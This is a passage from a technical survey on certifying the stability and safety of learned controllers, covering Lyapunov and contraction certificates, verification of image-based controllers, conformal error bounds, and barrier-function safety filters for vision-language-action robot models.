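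It can also be hard to find a V that falls at every step. A pendulum with a weak motor, for example, has to swing back and forth to gain speed, so it sometimes moves away from the upright position. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) therefore uses a condition that covers several steps. A weighted average of V over the next M states must be less than V at the current state, with weights that average at least 1.

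This condition still proves stability. The weighted average of V over the next M states must be lower than V is now, so at least one of those states has a lower V. The same holds from that state, which gives an endless sequence of states with falling V, each at most M steps after the last.

Long and colleagues give an example with the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) and the cost x² + u². The optimal policy stabilizes the plant whenever the discount factor is above 1/3. A one-step method based on the value function proves this only above 0.81, and a two-step version lowers the threshold to 0.62.

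For trained policies, Long and colleagues add a correction network to the value function and train a second network to choose the weights. They tested a pendulum with M = 15 and a pole on a cart with M = 20, both of which had to swing up from below. For every policy they certified, the condition held at all 10,000 sampled pendulum states or all 1,000,000 sampled cart states. This is strong evidence but not a proof, because by the rule of three the condition could still fail on about 0.03 percent of the pendulum's states. They say that formally verifying such policies together with the learned weights is still too difficult for existing tools.

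They did obtain formal proofs for new controllers trained together with V, using fixed weights. Going from one step to three increased the certified volume from 43 to 90 for the pendulum, but only from 103 to 114 for the six-variable drone, and the proofs took longer. The multi-step condition also weakens the earlier guarantee, because the state may leave S for a few steps before it returns. A designer who needs S itself to be the safe set therefore cannot rely on this condition alone.

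### Contraction

A Lyapunov function proves convergence to one target, but a drone usually has to follow a changing path. A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories move closer together at a steady rate. If one of them is the planned path, the other converges to it.

Whether the policy contracts depends on how distance is measured. Under the clip policy, the distance between two states of the small plant halves at each step if both are between −1 and 1, but grows by a factor of 1.5 if both are between 1 and 2. A different measure of distance, or metric, divides the length of a short interval near x by (2 − |x|)². Between 1 and 2, the interval's length and its distance from the limit at 2 both grow by a factor of 1.5, so its weighted length is multiplied by 1.5/1.5², or 2/3. Between −1 and 1, the weighted length falls by at least half. The policy therefore contracts everywhere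 between −2 and 2 under this metric.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train the metric and the controller together. They require that a certain state-dependent matrix not stretch any direction. To verify this, they compute an interval for each entry over a whole region of states and check the worst case. For a drone with ten state variables, the matrix has 100 entries, so trying every combination of upper and lower limits would take more than 10^30 checks. A theorem about interval matrices reduces this to 1,024.

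They also rewrote the condition to suit interval arithmetic. In a one-variable example, the usual formula gives an upper bound of 1.5. An equivalent formula that repeats variables less often gives 0, which is just low enough for the proof.

Training took 644 seconds. The certified region allows positions up to 10 metres from the centre in each direction, speeds up to 5 metres per second on each axis and tilts up to 22.5 degrees. This is large for ten variables, but the convergence guarantee holds only while the drone and its planned path stay inside the region. Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that the drone stays inside, and some of their simulated flights left the region before returning.

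Their simplest guarantee covers this, but only for small starting errors. It requires a ball around the planned path to fit inside the region, and the starting error to be at most about a seventh of the ball's radius. The tilt limit is 0.39 radians, so the ball's radius cannot exceed 0.39. A drone whose only error is in position must therefore start within about 6 centimetres of the plan. The true range may be much wider, but calculating it requires shortest paths under the learned metric, which are hard to find. The proof also puts no limit on the control inputs, although every real motor has one.

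### Disturbances and noise

With a disturbance of at most 0.1 per step, the small plant can no longer settle at exactly zero. Under the clip policy, a state within 1 of zero moves to a distance of at most 0.5|x| + 0.1 from zero, which is smaller than |x| only when |x| is above 0.2. Farther out, the next state is at most 1.5|x| − 0.9 from zero, which is smaller than |x| only when |x| is below 1.8. So x² falls whenever |x| is between 0.2 and 1.8. A state that starts in this range stays within 1.8 of zero forever and settles to within about 0.2.

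*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) proves guarantees of this form for learned controllers. Outside a small ball around the target, V must fall for every disturbance up to a known size. On a pendulum with friction and a varying external torque, the certified region covered 72 to 75 percent of the states considered, compared with 23 percent for a standard linear controller and 29 percent for an earlier neural method.

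Their networks have built-in Lipschitz bounds, which also make it possible to bound the second and third derivatives of V. When the verifier uses only the Lipschitz constant, the error of its bound on a small box shrinks in proportion to the box's width. With a bound on the second derivative, the error shrinks with the square of the width, so the verifier can use larger boxes. For a smooth function of n variables and a tolerance δ, the worst-case number of boxes then grows like (1/δ)^(n/2) instead of (1/δ)^n.

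The exponent still contains n, the number of variables, so the proof takes much longer for larger systems. On one graphics processor, the slowest part took 0.7 seconds for the two-variable pendulum, about 8 minutes for a six-variable drone and 9.5 hours for an eight-variable robot arm. Halving the Lipschitz bound on V reduced the time for the robot arm to 5.1 hours.

When noise follows a bell curve, only a probabilistic guarantee is possible. For this case, Kong and colleagues bound the probability that the machine reaches a goal before it enters an unsafe area, with no time limit. Their certificate V is never negative. It is at most 1 at the starting states and at least β in the unsafe area, and its expected value falls until the machine reaches the goal or the unsafe area. If the machine enters the unsafe area with probability p, the expected value of V is at least pβ. That expected value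 never exceeds its starting limit of 1, so p is at most 1/β. A 95 percent guarantee therefore needs β = 20.

To get a proof, training must satisfy these conditions on every cell of a grid, and the computing time rises steeply with the number of state variables. On a test system of adjustable size, certifying 95 percent took 14 seconds with two state variables, 11 minutes with three, 71 minutes with four and almost 32 hours with five. Training a controller and certificate together took almost 23 hours for a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to move from near-hover to forward flight.

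For ten variables, Kong and colleagues replaced the grid with a million random states and needed only 94 seconds. The result is weaker because it shows, with very high confidence, only that the conditions hold outside a set of states with a probability of at most 0.013 percent under the sampling distribution. Reaching the goal is guaranteed only if the conditions also hold on that set.

### Proofs that transfer to a network

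Another approach starts with a proof that does not involve a network. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems in which a program makes decisions at intervals while the physical state changes continuously. KeYmaera X is a tool for constructing and checking proofs in this logic. A standard example is a car that must stop before an obstacle.

Suppose the car is a distance d from the obstacle and moves at speed v. It can brake at rate B, accelerate at up to A, and make a new decision every T seconds. It can still stop in time if

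d ≥ v²/(2B).

Before accelerating, the car needs enough room to travel for T seconds at full acceleration and then stop from the higher speed:

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

If the second inequality holds, the controller may choose any acceleration up to A. Otherwise, it must brake fully. A rule like this, which gives the safe actions in each state, is called a control envelope. Both choices preserve the first inequality, because full braking reduces its two sides by the same amount and the second inequality ensures that the car still has room to stop after accelerating. The car therefore never hits the obstacle, however long it drives. At 20 metres per second, with B = 5, A = 2 and T = 0.5, the car needs 40 metres to stop and may accelerate only if the obstacle is at least about 54 metres away.

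*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that transfers such a proof to a network. It turns the envelope into a condition on each of the network's outputs. In the car example, for every d and v that satisfy the first inequality, the network must output an acceleration that the envelope allows. If a network verifier confirms this, the existing proof also covers the car with the network in control, for unlimited time. Vancomycert, the drug-dosing system from the first section, has the same two-part structure.

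The envelope contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built Mosaic, which splits a polynomial condition into simpler ones that existing verifiers can handle and remains sound and complete for ReLU networks. They applied it to networks for vertical aircraft collision avoidance, proving safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and mapping the regions of unsafe decisions in others.

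The proof of the envelope holds for any positive values of A, B and T. It also remains valid after the network is retrained, so an engineer needs to repeat only the network check. Learned certificates usually lack this advantage, because the condition on V involves the controller's own actions. However, a person has to find the envelope. This is easy for a car on a straight road and much harder for a walking robot, where no simple formula gives the states from which it can avoid a fall.

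### How far the certificates reach

The full proofs for learned Lyapunov functions described here cover at most eight variables, and the contraction proof covers ten. Real robots have many more. The policy that made the humanoid robot TOCABI walk takes 49 inputs, and splitting each input's range in two gives about 560 trillion boxes. Faster computers alone will not solve this problem, because each additional variable can multiply the work.

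Training also becomes harder as the dimension grows. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out that the region of attraction then occupies a vanishing share of the box, so almost all random training states fall outside the region. Its method uses gradient steps to find useful states and expands the box during training.

All of these proofs also need equations for the plant. Ladner and colleagues describe a drone stability benchmark from the verification competition in which a small ReLU network replaces the drone's equations, so a proof there applies to the network's approximation of the drone. A certificate can allow for model errors if an engineer knows how large they can be. Wei and colleagues treat the difference between the model and the machine as another disturbance, and note that the guarantee is then exactly as strong as the bound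 on that difference. But test data alone cannot strictly bound the error at every state in a region.

A certified region smaller than the true one is a less serious problem, because the guarantee still holds inside it. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) proves stability in one region for a controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet. V also falls at many states outside that region, which suggests that the controller works over a wider range. An engineer can often certify some of that wider range with a different V or a longer computation. But the machine has no guarantee when a strong push or an unusual starting state puts it outside the certified region.

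## What can be proved when the input is a camera image?

Almost every proof in the last three sections concerns a controller that receives the plant's state as a short list of numbers. Many driving and robot networks receive images instead. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper on networks that locate key points in images, notes that few verification studies handle camera images directly. Proofs are harder for images because images have far more input values than states do and, more fundamentally, because nobody knows how to write down the property to be proved.

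### The missing input set

When the input is the state, the input set X of an output guarantee is easy to define, for example as every x from −2 to 2. When the input is a camera image, the requirement is about the world, such as "brake whenever a stopped car is 5 metres ahead", so X is the set of all images the camera could record in that situation. These images vary with the car's colour, the weather and everything else on the road. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) points out that there is no known way to describe this set mathematically.

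Verification is not useful if X contains every possible image. Even an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10^308 possible versions, nearly all of which look like static. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains that a verifier given all possible images always finds a counterexample, but experts reject it because it is so unlike anything a camera records.

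Most verification of image networks therefore starts from one photograph and lets each pixel value change slightly. The resulting set of images is easy to define, but it covers only that scene with faint noise, not the same scene from a slightly different position. Suppose a camera shows the small plant's state as a white bar on a black background, with the bar's right end at x. If that end moves right by one pixel, one pixel changes from 0 to 1. A limit on pixel changes loose enough to allow this also lets every other pixel take any value, so it admits every possible image. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) makes the same objection about camera angles, since a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel.

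### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to produce the images. This network is the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where another network, the discriminator, learns to tell the generator's images from the training images. The generator takes the plant's state and two extra numbers, called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state.

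Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives a single network with only four inputs, and existing methods for state-based controllers can analyse it. X is now the set of images the generator can produce for the given states.

The test used a simulated Cessna taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. Software reduces each image from a camera on the right wing to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A network then estimates the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The generator was trained on 10,000 flight-simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway.

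Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells and computed the range of steering angles for each. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft starting with a heading error of up to 10 degrees reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and never leaves it. The cells they could not prove safe lie near the edges, with the aircraft pointing outward.

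These proofs apply to generated images, so a generator that leaves out difficult images makes the proof easier and less useful. One of Katz and colleagues' generators produced only views of the runway between the dashes of the centreline. To detect such gaps, they used a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator could produce. This test can reveal that the generator has missed part of its training data, but not that the data lack rain, darkness or another runway.

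Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, used the flight simulator itself instead of the generator. They rendered a colour image at each of about a million states on a grid, recorded the controller's action, and computed the states from which the aircraft would leave the runway. Many of these were near the runway's edges, where an aircraft pointing away from the centre has little of the runway in view and the network misjudges its position. The method can find failures but cannot prove safety, because it samples the controller only at the grid points.

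### Emergency braking

The taxiing proof's bounds were loose because it treated the state and the steering angle within a cell as independent and rounded the result to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues reduced both errors. They attached the plant model to the generator and controller, which preserves the link between state and action, and they chained two or three control steps into one large network before rounding. The region near the centreline where the taxiing aircraft ends up shrank from 661 cells to 240.

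They also analysed a car that approaches a stopped vehicle and must brake in time, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the possible distances, up to 60 metres, and speeds, up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. In simulations, the car collided from 3,463 of these cells. With greyscale images and 20 braking decisions per second, the method proved no cells safe when it analysed one step at a time, 384 when it analysed two steps together, and 2,669 with three. The three-step analysis left 3,868 cells undecided.

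The one-step analysis failed because a slow car moves much less than the width of a cell in a twentieth of a second. After rounding, the car might appear to move a full cell closer to the obstacle at every step, so repeated steps eventually produce a collision that could not happen. When Cai and colleagues halved the number of decisions per second, the controller became slightly worse, but the undecided share fell from 38.7 to 7.4 percent.

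In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) used the same generator to prove 6,536 cells of the original problem safe and find collisions starting from the remaining 3,464. More than half of the proofs combined a forward calculation with one that worked backward from the collision. The analysis took 1,043 hours, or about six weeks, on a graphics processor.

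Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe with any controller. In Akinwande and colleagues' plant model, full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s², so a car at speed v (in m/s) needs v²/15.86 metres to stop. In about 32 percent of the starting states, the available distance is shorter than this, so a collision is unavoidable.

The complete proof still depends on an image generator that is a poor substitute for the camera. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the generator's images scored 0.449 against simulated camera images it had not been trained on. The generator reproduced the scene's average brightness but lost much of its structure.

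### Pixel bounds from geometry

If engineers know how the image is drawn, they can compute X instead of learning it. In the bar example, suppose each pixel covers 0.1 units of the state x. The pixel that covers 1.0 to 1.1 has brightness 10x − 10 while the bar's end is inside it. If x is between 1.02 and 1.06, this pixel's brightness is between 0.2 and 0.6, and all the other pixels are fixed. The formula also shows how the pixel's brightness depends on x, which a separate range for each pixel would not.

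Estornell and colleagues apply this idea to scenes with several moving parts. Their method works in four steps:

1. Divide the scene into objects, such as the two arms of a robot, and record which pixels belong to each.
2. Express each object's rotation and position as functions of the state.
3. For a given range of states, compute linear upper and lower bounds on every pixel of each object, then combine the objects into bounds on the whole image.
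4. Pass these bounds through the controller and the plant model to get bounds on the next state.

The method was tested on three simulated tasks: a pendulum, a pole on a cart, and Acrobot, which has two linked arms. The controllers received colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 values. At that size, bounding the images for one time step took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. The method produced useful reachable sets for several steps, although the bounds loosened over time and tended to be looser for larger images.

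If the drawing rule is exact, this proof covers the true images, not just an approximation of them. The rule is exact for these tasks because a short program draws the images. No such program exists for images of a real street, and the method would also need a list of every object that could appear. Estornell and colleagues say that using the method on real machines would require further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

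### Learned world models

A world model is a network that predicts what a machine will observe. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, use one that produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that a GAN's latent variables hinder verification. These numbers have no physical meaning, so engineers must allow a wide range for them, which makes the generator produce far more variation than the camera does.

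Training rewards the model for producing images that match the real ones, especially in the pixels that most affect the controller, and that lead the controller to choose nearly the same action. The second requirement matters because an image can look right and still lead to the wrong action. On the Mountain Car task, adding this requirement raised the average pixel error from 0.0023 to 0.0029 but cut the error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018.

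Geng, Li and colleagues compared their model with a GAN on a simulated braking car and three standard control tasks, over 20 steps with 96-by-96-pixel images. Their model gave bounds on how well the system met its requirement that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than the GAN's. For a pole on a cart with four uncertain state variables, a new way of splitting the starting set left 8 percent of it undecided, compared with 22 percent when they split every variable. For the braking car, which also had four uncertain quantities, 56 percent remained undecided.

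Part of the improvement comes from proving less, because a proof that uses only one image per state does not cover changes in lighting or background. Akinwande and colleagues criticise this and reintroduce the variation through latent variables that are physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. The proof then applies to known conditions, whereas a range for a GAN's latent variables has no clear meaning outside the network.

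Their model for the colour version of the braking problem has 29,000 parameters and a structural similarity score of 0.823, while the earlier GAN has 3.86 million parameters and a score of 0.489. After 550 hours on a graphics processor, they had proved 4,677 of the 10,000 cells safe and found collisions starting from 3,498. Nearly all of the other 1,825 had not yet been analysed.

This result is for a modified controller. The part that estimates distances from images was replaced because the original uses attention, which is hard to bound. The table compares three versions, each with about ten hours of computation.

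| Distance reader | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

The most accurate network was by far the hardest to verify, so an engineer who chose a network for ease of verification would get a car that judges distances less than half as accurately.

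Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their world models only on simulated images and name real camera data as a next step. No theorem bounds the difference between their model's images and those of the camera it replaces, and Geng, Li and colleagues' model has no such bound either. With that model, the braking car's paths differed from those with the simulator's camera images by about 4 percent of the range of states.

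### A classifier inside the network

Cheng and colleagues worked with a network that Audi developed to compute a car's next waypoint and direction from camera images. They trained a small classifier to recognise a condition such as "the road bends to the right" from the values of neurons near the network's output, using images that people had labelled. They did not try to model the camera.

The classifier and the network's last layers use the same neuron values. A verifier can therefore look for values at which the classifier reports a right-hand bend but the network steers far to the left. If it finds none, it has proved the property without analysing the millions of pixels or the earlier layers.

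Without limits on the neuron values, the verifier would again find irrelevant counterexamples. Cheng and colleagues recorded the range of each neuron over the training images, and sometimes the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. The proof covers only values within these ranges, so a monitor has to check the values while the car is driving and warn when one falls outside.

Using images from a section of the German A9 motorway, they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on such a road, and suspected a weakness in the network itself. The classifier did little better than chance at detecting some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane. They suggested that the last layers had already discarded information that the network did not need for its output.

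The proof assumes that the classifier classifies every image correctly, including those outside its training data. If it misses a bend, the proof does not cover that image. Suppose 10 percent of images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses 1 percent of these. The proof then does not cover one image in 1,000, and the misses may come in a row because consecutive images look alike. The method also checks only single decisions, not where the car will go.

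### Bounding the error in the reading

When a network estimates the state from an image and a separate rule chooses the action, engineers can split the proof in two. The first part establishes a limit on the estimation error. The second part proves, without using images, that the closed loop is safe for every error within that limit. Some researchers call such a limit a perception contract.

For the small plant, let the reading be r = x + e, with an error e of at most 0.1 in size, and let the controller be u = −clip(r, −1, 1). When r is between −1 and 1, the next state is

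1.5x − (x + e) = 0.5x − e.

The error thus acts like the disturbance in the last section. When |x| is above 1.1, the reading always has the correct sign and a magnitude above 1, so the controller applies its full action and the error has no effect. The state therefore moves inward whenever |x| is between 0.2 and 2. From 1.9, it is within 0.23 of zero after at most 11 steps, and from any start strictly between −2 and 2, it ends up within about 0.2 of zero.

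The same argument works for any error limit E below 1, and the state ends up within about 2E of zero. With an error of 1.1, the controller can fail. If x is 1.9 and the reading is 0.8, the next state is 1.5 × 1.9 − 0.8 = 2.05, which is too far from zero for the controller to bring it back. The proof therefore gives the vision system's engineers a target of keeping the error below 1.

An end-to-end controller in the narrow sense produces no reading to check, so engineers can instead compare its action with the one a state-based controller would take. If the two actions never differ by more than 0.1, the difference acts like a physical disturbance. Unlike an error in the reading, this disturbance also matters near the edges, so the safe range shrinks to between −1.8 and 1.8.

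### Conformal prediction

The hard part is to establish the error limit for a real camera. Conformal prediction is a method for deriving one from recorded data, and it makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. Engineers collect N calibration errors, sort them from smallest to largest, and take the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new error is no larger than this value with probability at least 1 − α.

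Suppose engineers run the small plant nine times, for 100 steps each, with a second instrument that measures the true state. They record the largest reading error in each run and get 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.10. For 90 percent confidence, α is 0.1 and the position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the limit is the ninth value, 0.10. If a tenth run is just like the others, its error is equally likely to take any place in the order of all ten, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest.

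So with probability at least 90 percent, the reading error in a new run never exceeds 0.1. In that case, the worst-case argument above shows that the plant stays safe for those 100 steps. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that if the error limits hold throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α, the true states stay inside the worst-case reachable sets with at least that probability.

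Using the largest error in each run makes the limit hold for the whole run. If the engineers calibrated every step separately, they would need 99.9 percent confidence at each of the 100 steps to guarantee 90 percent overall.

A single limit can be too cautious when the error depends on the state, for example because images blur at high speed. Geng, Waite and colleagues divide the states into regions, give each region its own limit, and split the permitted failure probability among them. They use optimisation to choose the regions and shares to try to keep the reachable sets small. If two regions get 5 percent each, the total is still 10 percent, but each region needs at least 19 calibration runs to get any limit. They tested the method on an image-based version of Mountain Car and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. In both cases, the reachable sets were much smaller than with limits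 that varied only over time.

Other recent work uses calibrated error limits in controllers that must satisfy a safety constraint. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) concerns a robot that must keep another robot in its camera's view. Position errors are larger near the edge of the image, so the method calibrates different regions separately. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) computes regions that should contain a person's joints in the near future and passes them to a component that keeps the robot safe. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) enlarges the region around each detected obstacle by a calibrated amount.

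### Probability and the worst case

Unlike the proofs about generators and world models, conformal prediction can use data from the real camera. It also works for networks of any size because it needs only their outputs. The verification tool NNV includes a conformal method for this reason. Kaulen and colleagues report that this method scales better to large networks and inputs than NNV's other methods but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

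Such a guarantee covers a typical input, not the worst one. The faulty network from the section on testing works correctly except when x is between 1.9 and 1.9004. If a tool calibrates on 999 random states between −2 and 2, it has about a 90 percent chance of missing the fault. If it does miss the fault, it can still correctly report that a new random state is safe with 99.9 percent probability.

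The method needs at least 99 calibration runs for a 99 percent guarantee and about a billion for a failure probability of one in a billion. In the nine-run example, the guarantee is still only 90 percent, even though every error is far below 1, the size at which the small plant becomes unsafe. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, so it cannot rule out a rare, very large error.

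The 90 percent is also an average over the sets of calibration runs that the engineers might have collected. With nine runs, the limit has a 13 percent chance (0.8⁹) of covering less than 80 percent of future runs. The engineers would need 29 runs to be 95 percent sure that the largest recorded error covers at least 90 percent of future runs.

All of these figures assume that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The assumption fails if the engineers calibrate by day and the machine works at night. It can also fail after they retrain the controller, because a different policy leads the machine to different states and therefore different images. A worst-case proof does not need this assumption, but it starts from a limit that must hold for every image.

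A large safety margin makes the guarantee less sensitive to such changes. The small plant stays safe even if the errors at night are five times as large as in the nine daytime runs. But if glare makes the network estimate the state as 0 when it is actually 1.8, the controller does nothing, and the next state is 2.7.

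## Do safety filters give large robot and driving models a guarantee?

OpenVLA is about 50 times larger than the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. Besides their size, vision-language-action models are hard to verify because they produce actions in ways that multiply the work needed for a proof.

A model that decodes tokens outputs an action one number at a time, and each number becomes part of the input for the next. A slight change in the image can move a number to a different bin, which changes the input for every later number. If an action has seven numbers with 256 bins each, there are 256⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, possible actions. A verifier has to follow every sequence of numbers that its bounds cannot rule out.

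Other models use flow matching, which starts from random noise and turns it into actions in small steps. In π0.5, the model that most of the filters below were built for, the output is a chunk A of ten or so future actions. Each step computes

A ← A − v(A, o)/10,

where o is the observation (camera images, instruction and joint readings) and v is the direction that the network computes. After ten steps, A is the sequence of actions. A proof would have to pass bounds through ten copies of the network in a row, starting from noise that has no upper limit.

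Li and colleagues also point out that an attacker can change the image, the instruction and the joint readings together, and that small errors accumulate along a trajectory, so a certificate for a single decision is not enough.

A safety filter makes it unnecessary to analyze the model itself. The filter is a separate program that takes the model's proposed action and changes it only as much as a safety condition requires. Because the filter checks every action, its guarantee does not depend on how the model chose the action and would hold even if the proposals were random.

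### The nearest safe action

Most filters for robot arms use a control barrier function h, which is positive while the arm is safe. At each step, the filter solves a quadratic program:

minimise ‖u − u_model‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Here u_model is the proposed action, dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the action u, and α is a positive constant. Suppose h is the distance between the robot's hand and an obstacle, and α is 10 per second. A 5-centimetre gap may close at no more than 0.5 metres per second, and a 1-centimetre gap at no more than 0.1 metres per second. The hand therefore has to slow down as it approaches the obstacle, and it never reaches it. If the robot holds each command for 0.05 seconds, the gap to a stationary obstacle can shrink by at most half during each command.

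With one obstacle and velocity commands, the constraint is a single linear inequality, so the solution is the half-space projection from the section on built-in constraints. But the filter is outside the model, so engineers can add it without retraining the model.

For the small plant, h = 2 − |x|, and the next value of h must be at least (1 − γ) times the current one. With γ = 1, this is the projection layer's constraint, and at x = 1.8 it allows actions up to −0.7. With γ = 0.5, the next state can be at most 1.9, so the filter allows actions only up to −0.8. A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier.

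### AEGIS

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, present a filter called AEGIS. Its quadratic program needs the position and shape of the obstacle, which a vision-language-action model does not output, so AEGIS has its own perception system:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the way.
2. An object detector finds that object in the camera image.
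3. Depth cameras turn the image region into a cloud of points in space.
4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid around the points. A second ellipsoid represents the robot's hand.

The barrier function measures the separation between the two ellipsoids. Solving the program takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, about a fiftieth of the time the model takes.

Hu and colleagues also built a benchmark, SafeLIBERO, with 16 simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target and another with an obstacle in the robot's path. Across 1,600 runs, π0.5 alone avoided collisions in 17.1 percent and completed the task in 57.8 percent. With AEGIS, it avoided collisions in 68.9 percent and completed the task in 67.5 percent. Completion rose because a robot that hits an obstacle often knocks it over, and the fallen object then blocks the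 target.

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will never touch the obstacle if the system picks the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the hand. Almost a third of the runs still ended in a collision. In practice, the vision-language model sometimes picks the wrong object. The software also discards the farthest 20 percent of the points as likely errors before it fits the ellipsoid, so part of the obstacle can stick out if some of those points belong to it. The filter does not protect the forearm or elbow.

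### Moving obstacles

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, at the start of each run, because its vision-language model is too slow to use at every step. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found a faster source of information inside the robot model. A transformer has many attention heads, units that each compute weighted averages over the input. In π0.5, a few of these heads put most of their weight on the part of the image that shows the object the robot is about to reach for.

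Their filter, KNOWS, reads one such head at every step. It adds up the attention on each object over recent frames and divides by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. If one object scores clearly higher than the rest, the filter treats it as the target and everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle. Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds. Including object tracking and the quadratic program, each step takes 49 milliseconds, just under the 50 that the control rate allows.

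Park and colleagues added obstacles that move for a second and a half during the task. They compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's exact starting position from the simulator and never updated it. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, collisions occurred in 71 percent of runs with that filter and 27 percent with KNOWS. With stationary obstacles, KNOWS did somewhat worse than the filter, with collisions in 27 percent of runs compared with 21 percent.

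Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate. The program uses a linear approximation of the barrier, so when the hand turns, it can come closer to an obstacle than the formula predicts. When no action satisfies all the constraints, the filter stops the hand, which does not prevent a collision if the obstacle is moving toward the hand.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS to more of the arm. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and each adds one constraint to the quadratic program. To follow a moving obstacle, the software tracks a set of image points on it and shifts the obstacle's ellipsoid to match. The method assumes the obstacle does not turn much or change height.

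Across six motion patterns, the filter cut the collision rate from 65.6 to 27.3 percent, while task completion hardly changed. A collision means that the robot's actions moved the object by more than a millimetre, even without direct contact. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it.

Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested how much of the remaining failure comes from perception. With stationary obstacles, the five-ellipsoid filter had collisions in 25.2 percent of runs when it relied on cameras. It still had collisions in 14.4 percent when the simulator gave it the obstacles' exact shape and position, so better cameras would solve only part of the problem. The elbow and upper arm remain unprotected, and the filter only approximates how the other parts of the arm move when the hand does. If the program has no solution, the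 filter logs this and lets the model's original action through.

### The whole arm

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the entire arm and whatever it is holding. It divides the space around the robot into small cells and marks the occupied ones, instead of fitting an ellipsoid to one obstacle. It then computes a barrier function h for the whole scene by solving Poisson's equation, which sets the sum of h's second derivatives to a negative number throughout the free space and fixes h at zero on every surface. In one dimension, with walls at y = 0 and y = 1 and a second derivative of −2, the solution is h = y(1 − y), which is zero at both walls and positive between them.

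The filter enforces the barrier condition at several hundred sample points on the robot's surface. To cover the gaps between them, the software enlarges every obstacle by the maximum distance from any point on the surface to the nearest sample point. If all the sample points stay out of the enlarged obstacles, the whole surface stays out of the real ones. When the robot picks something up, the software adds sample points around the object.

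Finer cells make the map more accurate but slower to update. A grid of 1-centimetre cells for the whole workspace took 262 milliseconds per update, which is too slow for moving obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues combined a 3-centimetre grid for the whole workspace with a 1-centimetre grid for the area around the task, which took 8.5 milliseconds per update.

The VLPSA paper tested its own filter and AEGIS under the same rules, and gave AEGIS the obstacle's identity. The robot collided with something in 27.0 percent of runs with AEGIS and 8.8 percent with VLPSA. But it completed the task in 68.1 percent of runs with AEGIS and only 55.5 percent with VLPSA. The share of runs that were both safe and successful was about the same, at 54.4 percent with AEGIS and 52.1 percent with VLPSA. Some robots kept reaching for an object that the filter would not let them touch.

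The results for the four filters come from different tests with different definitions of a collision, so the table shows what each filter achieved against its own baseline and does not rank the filters.

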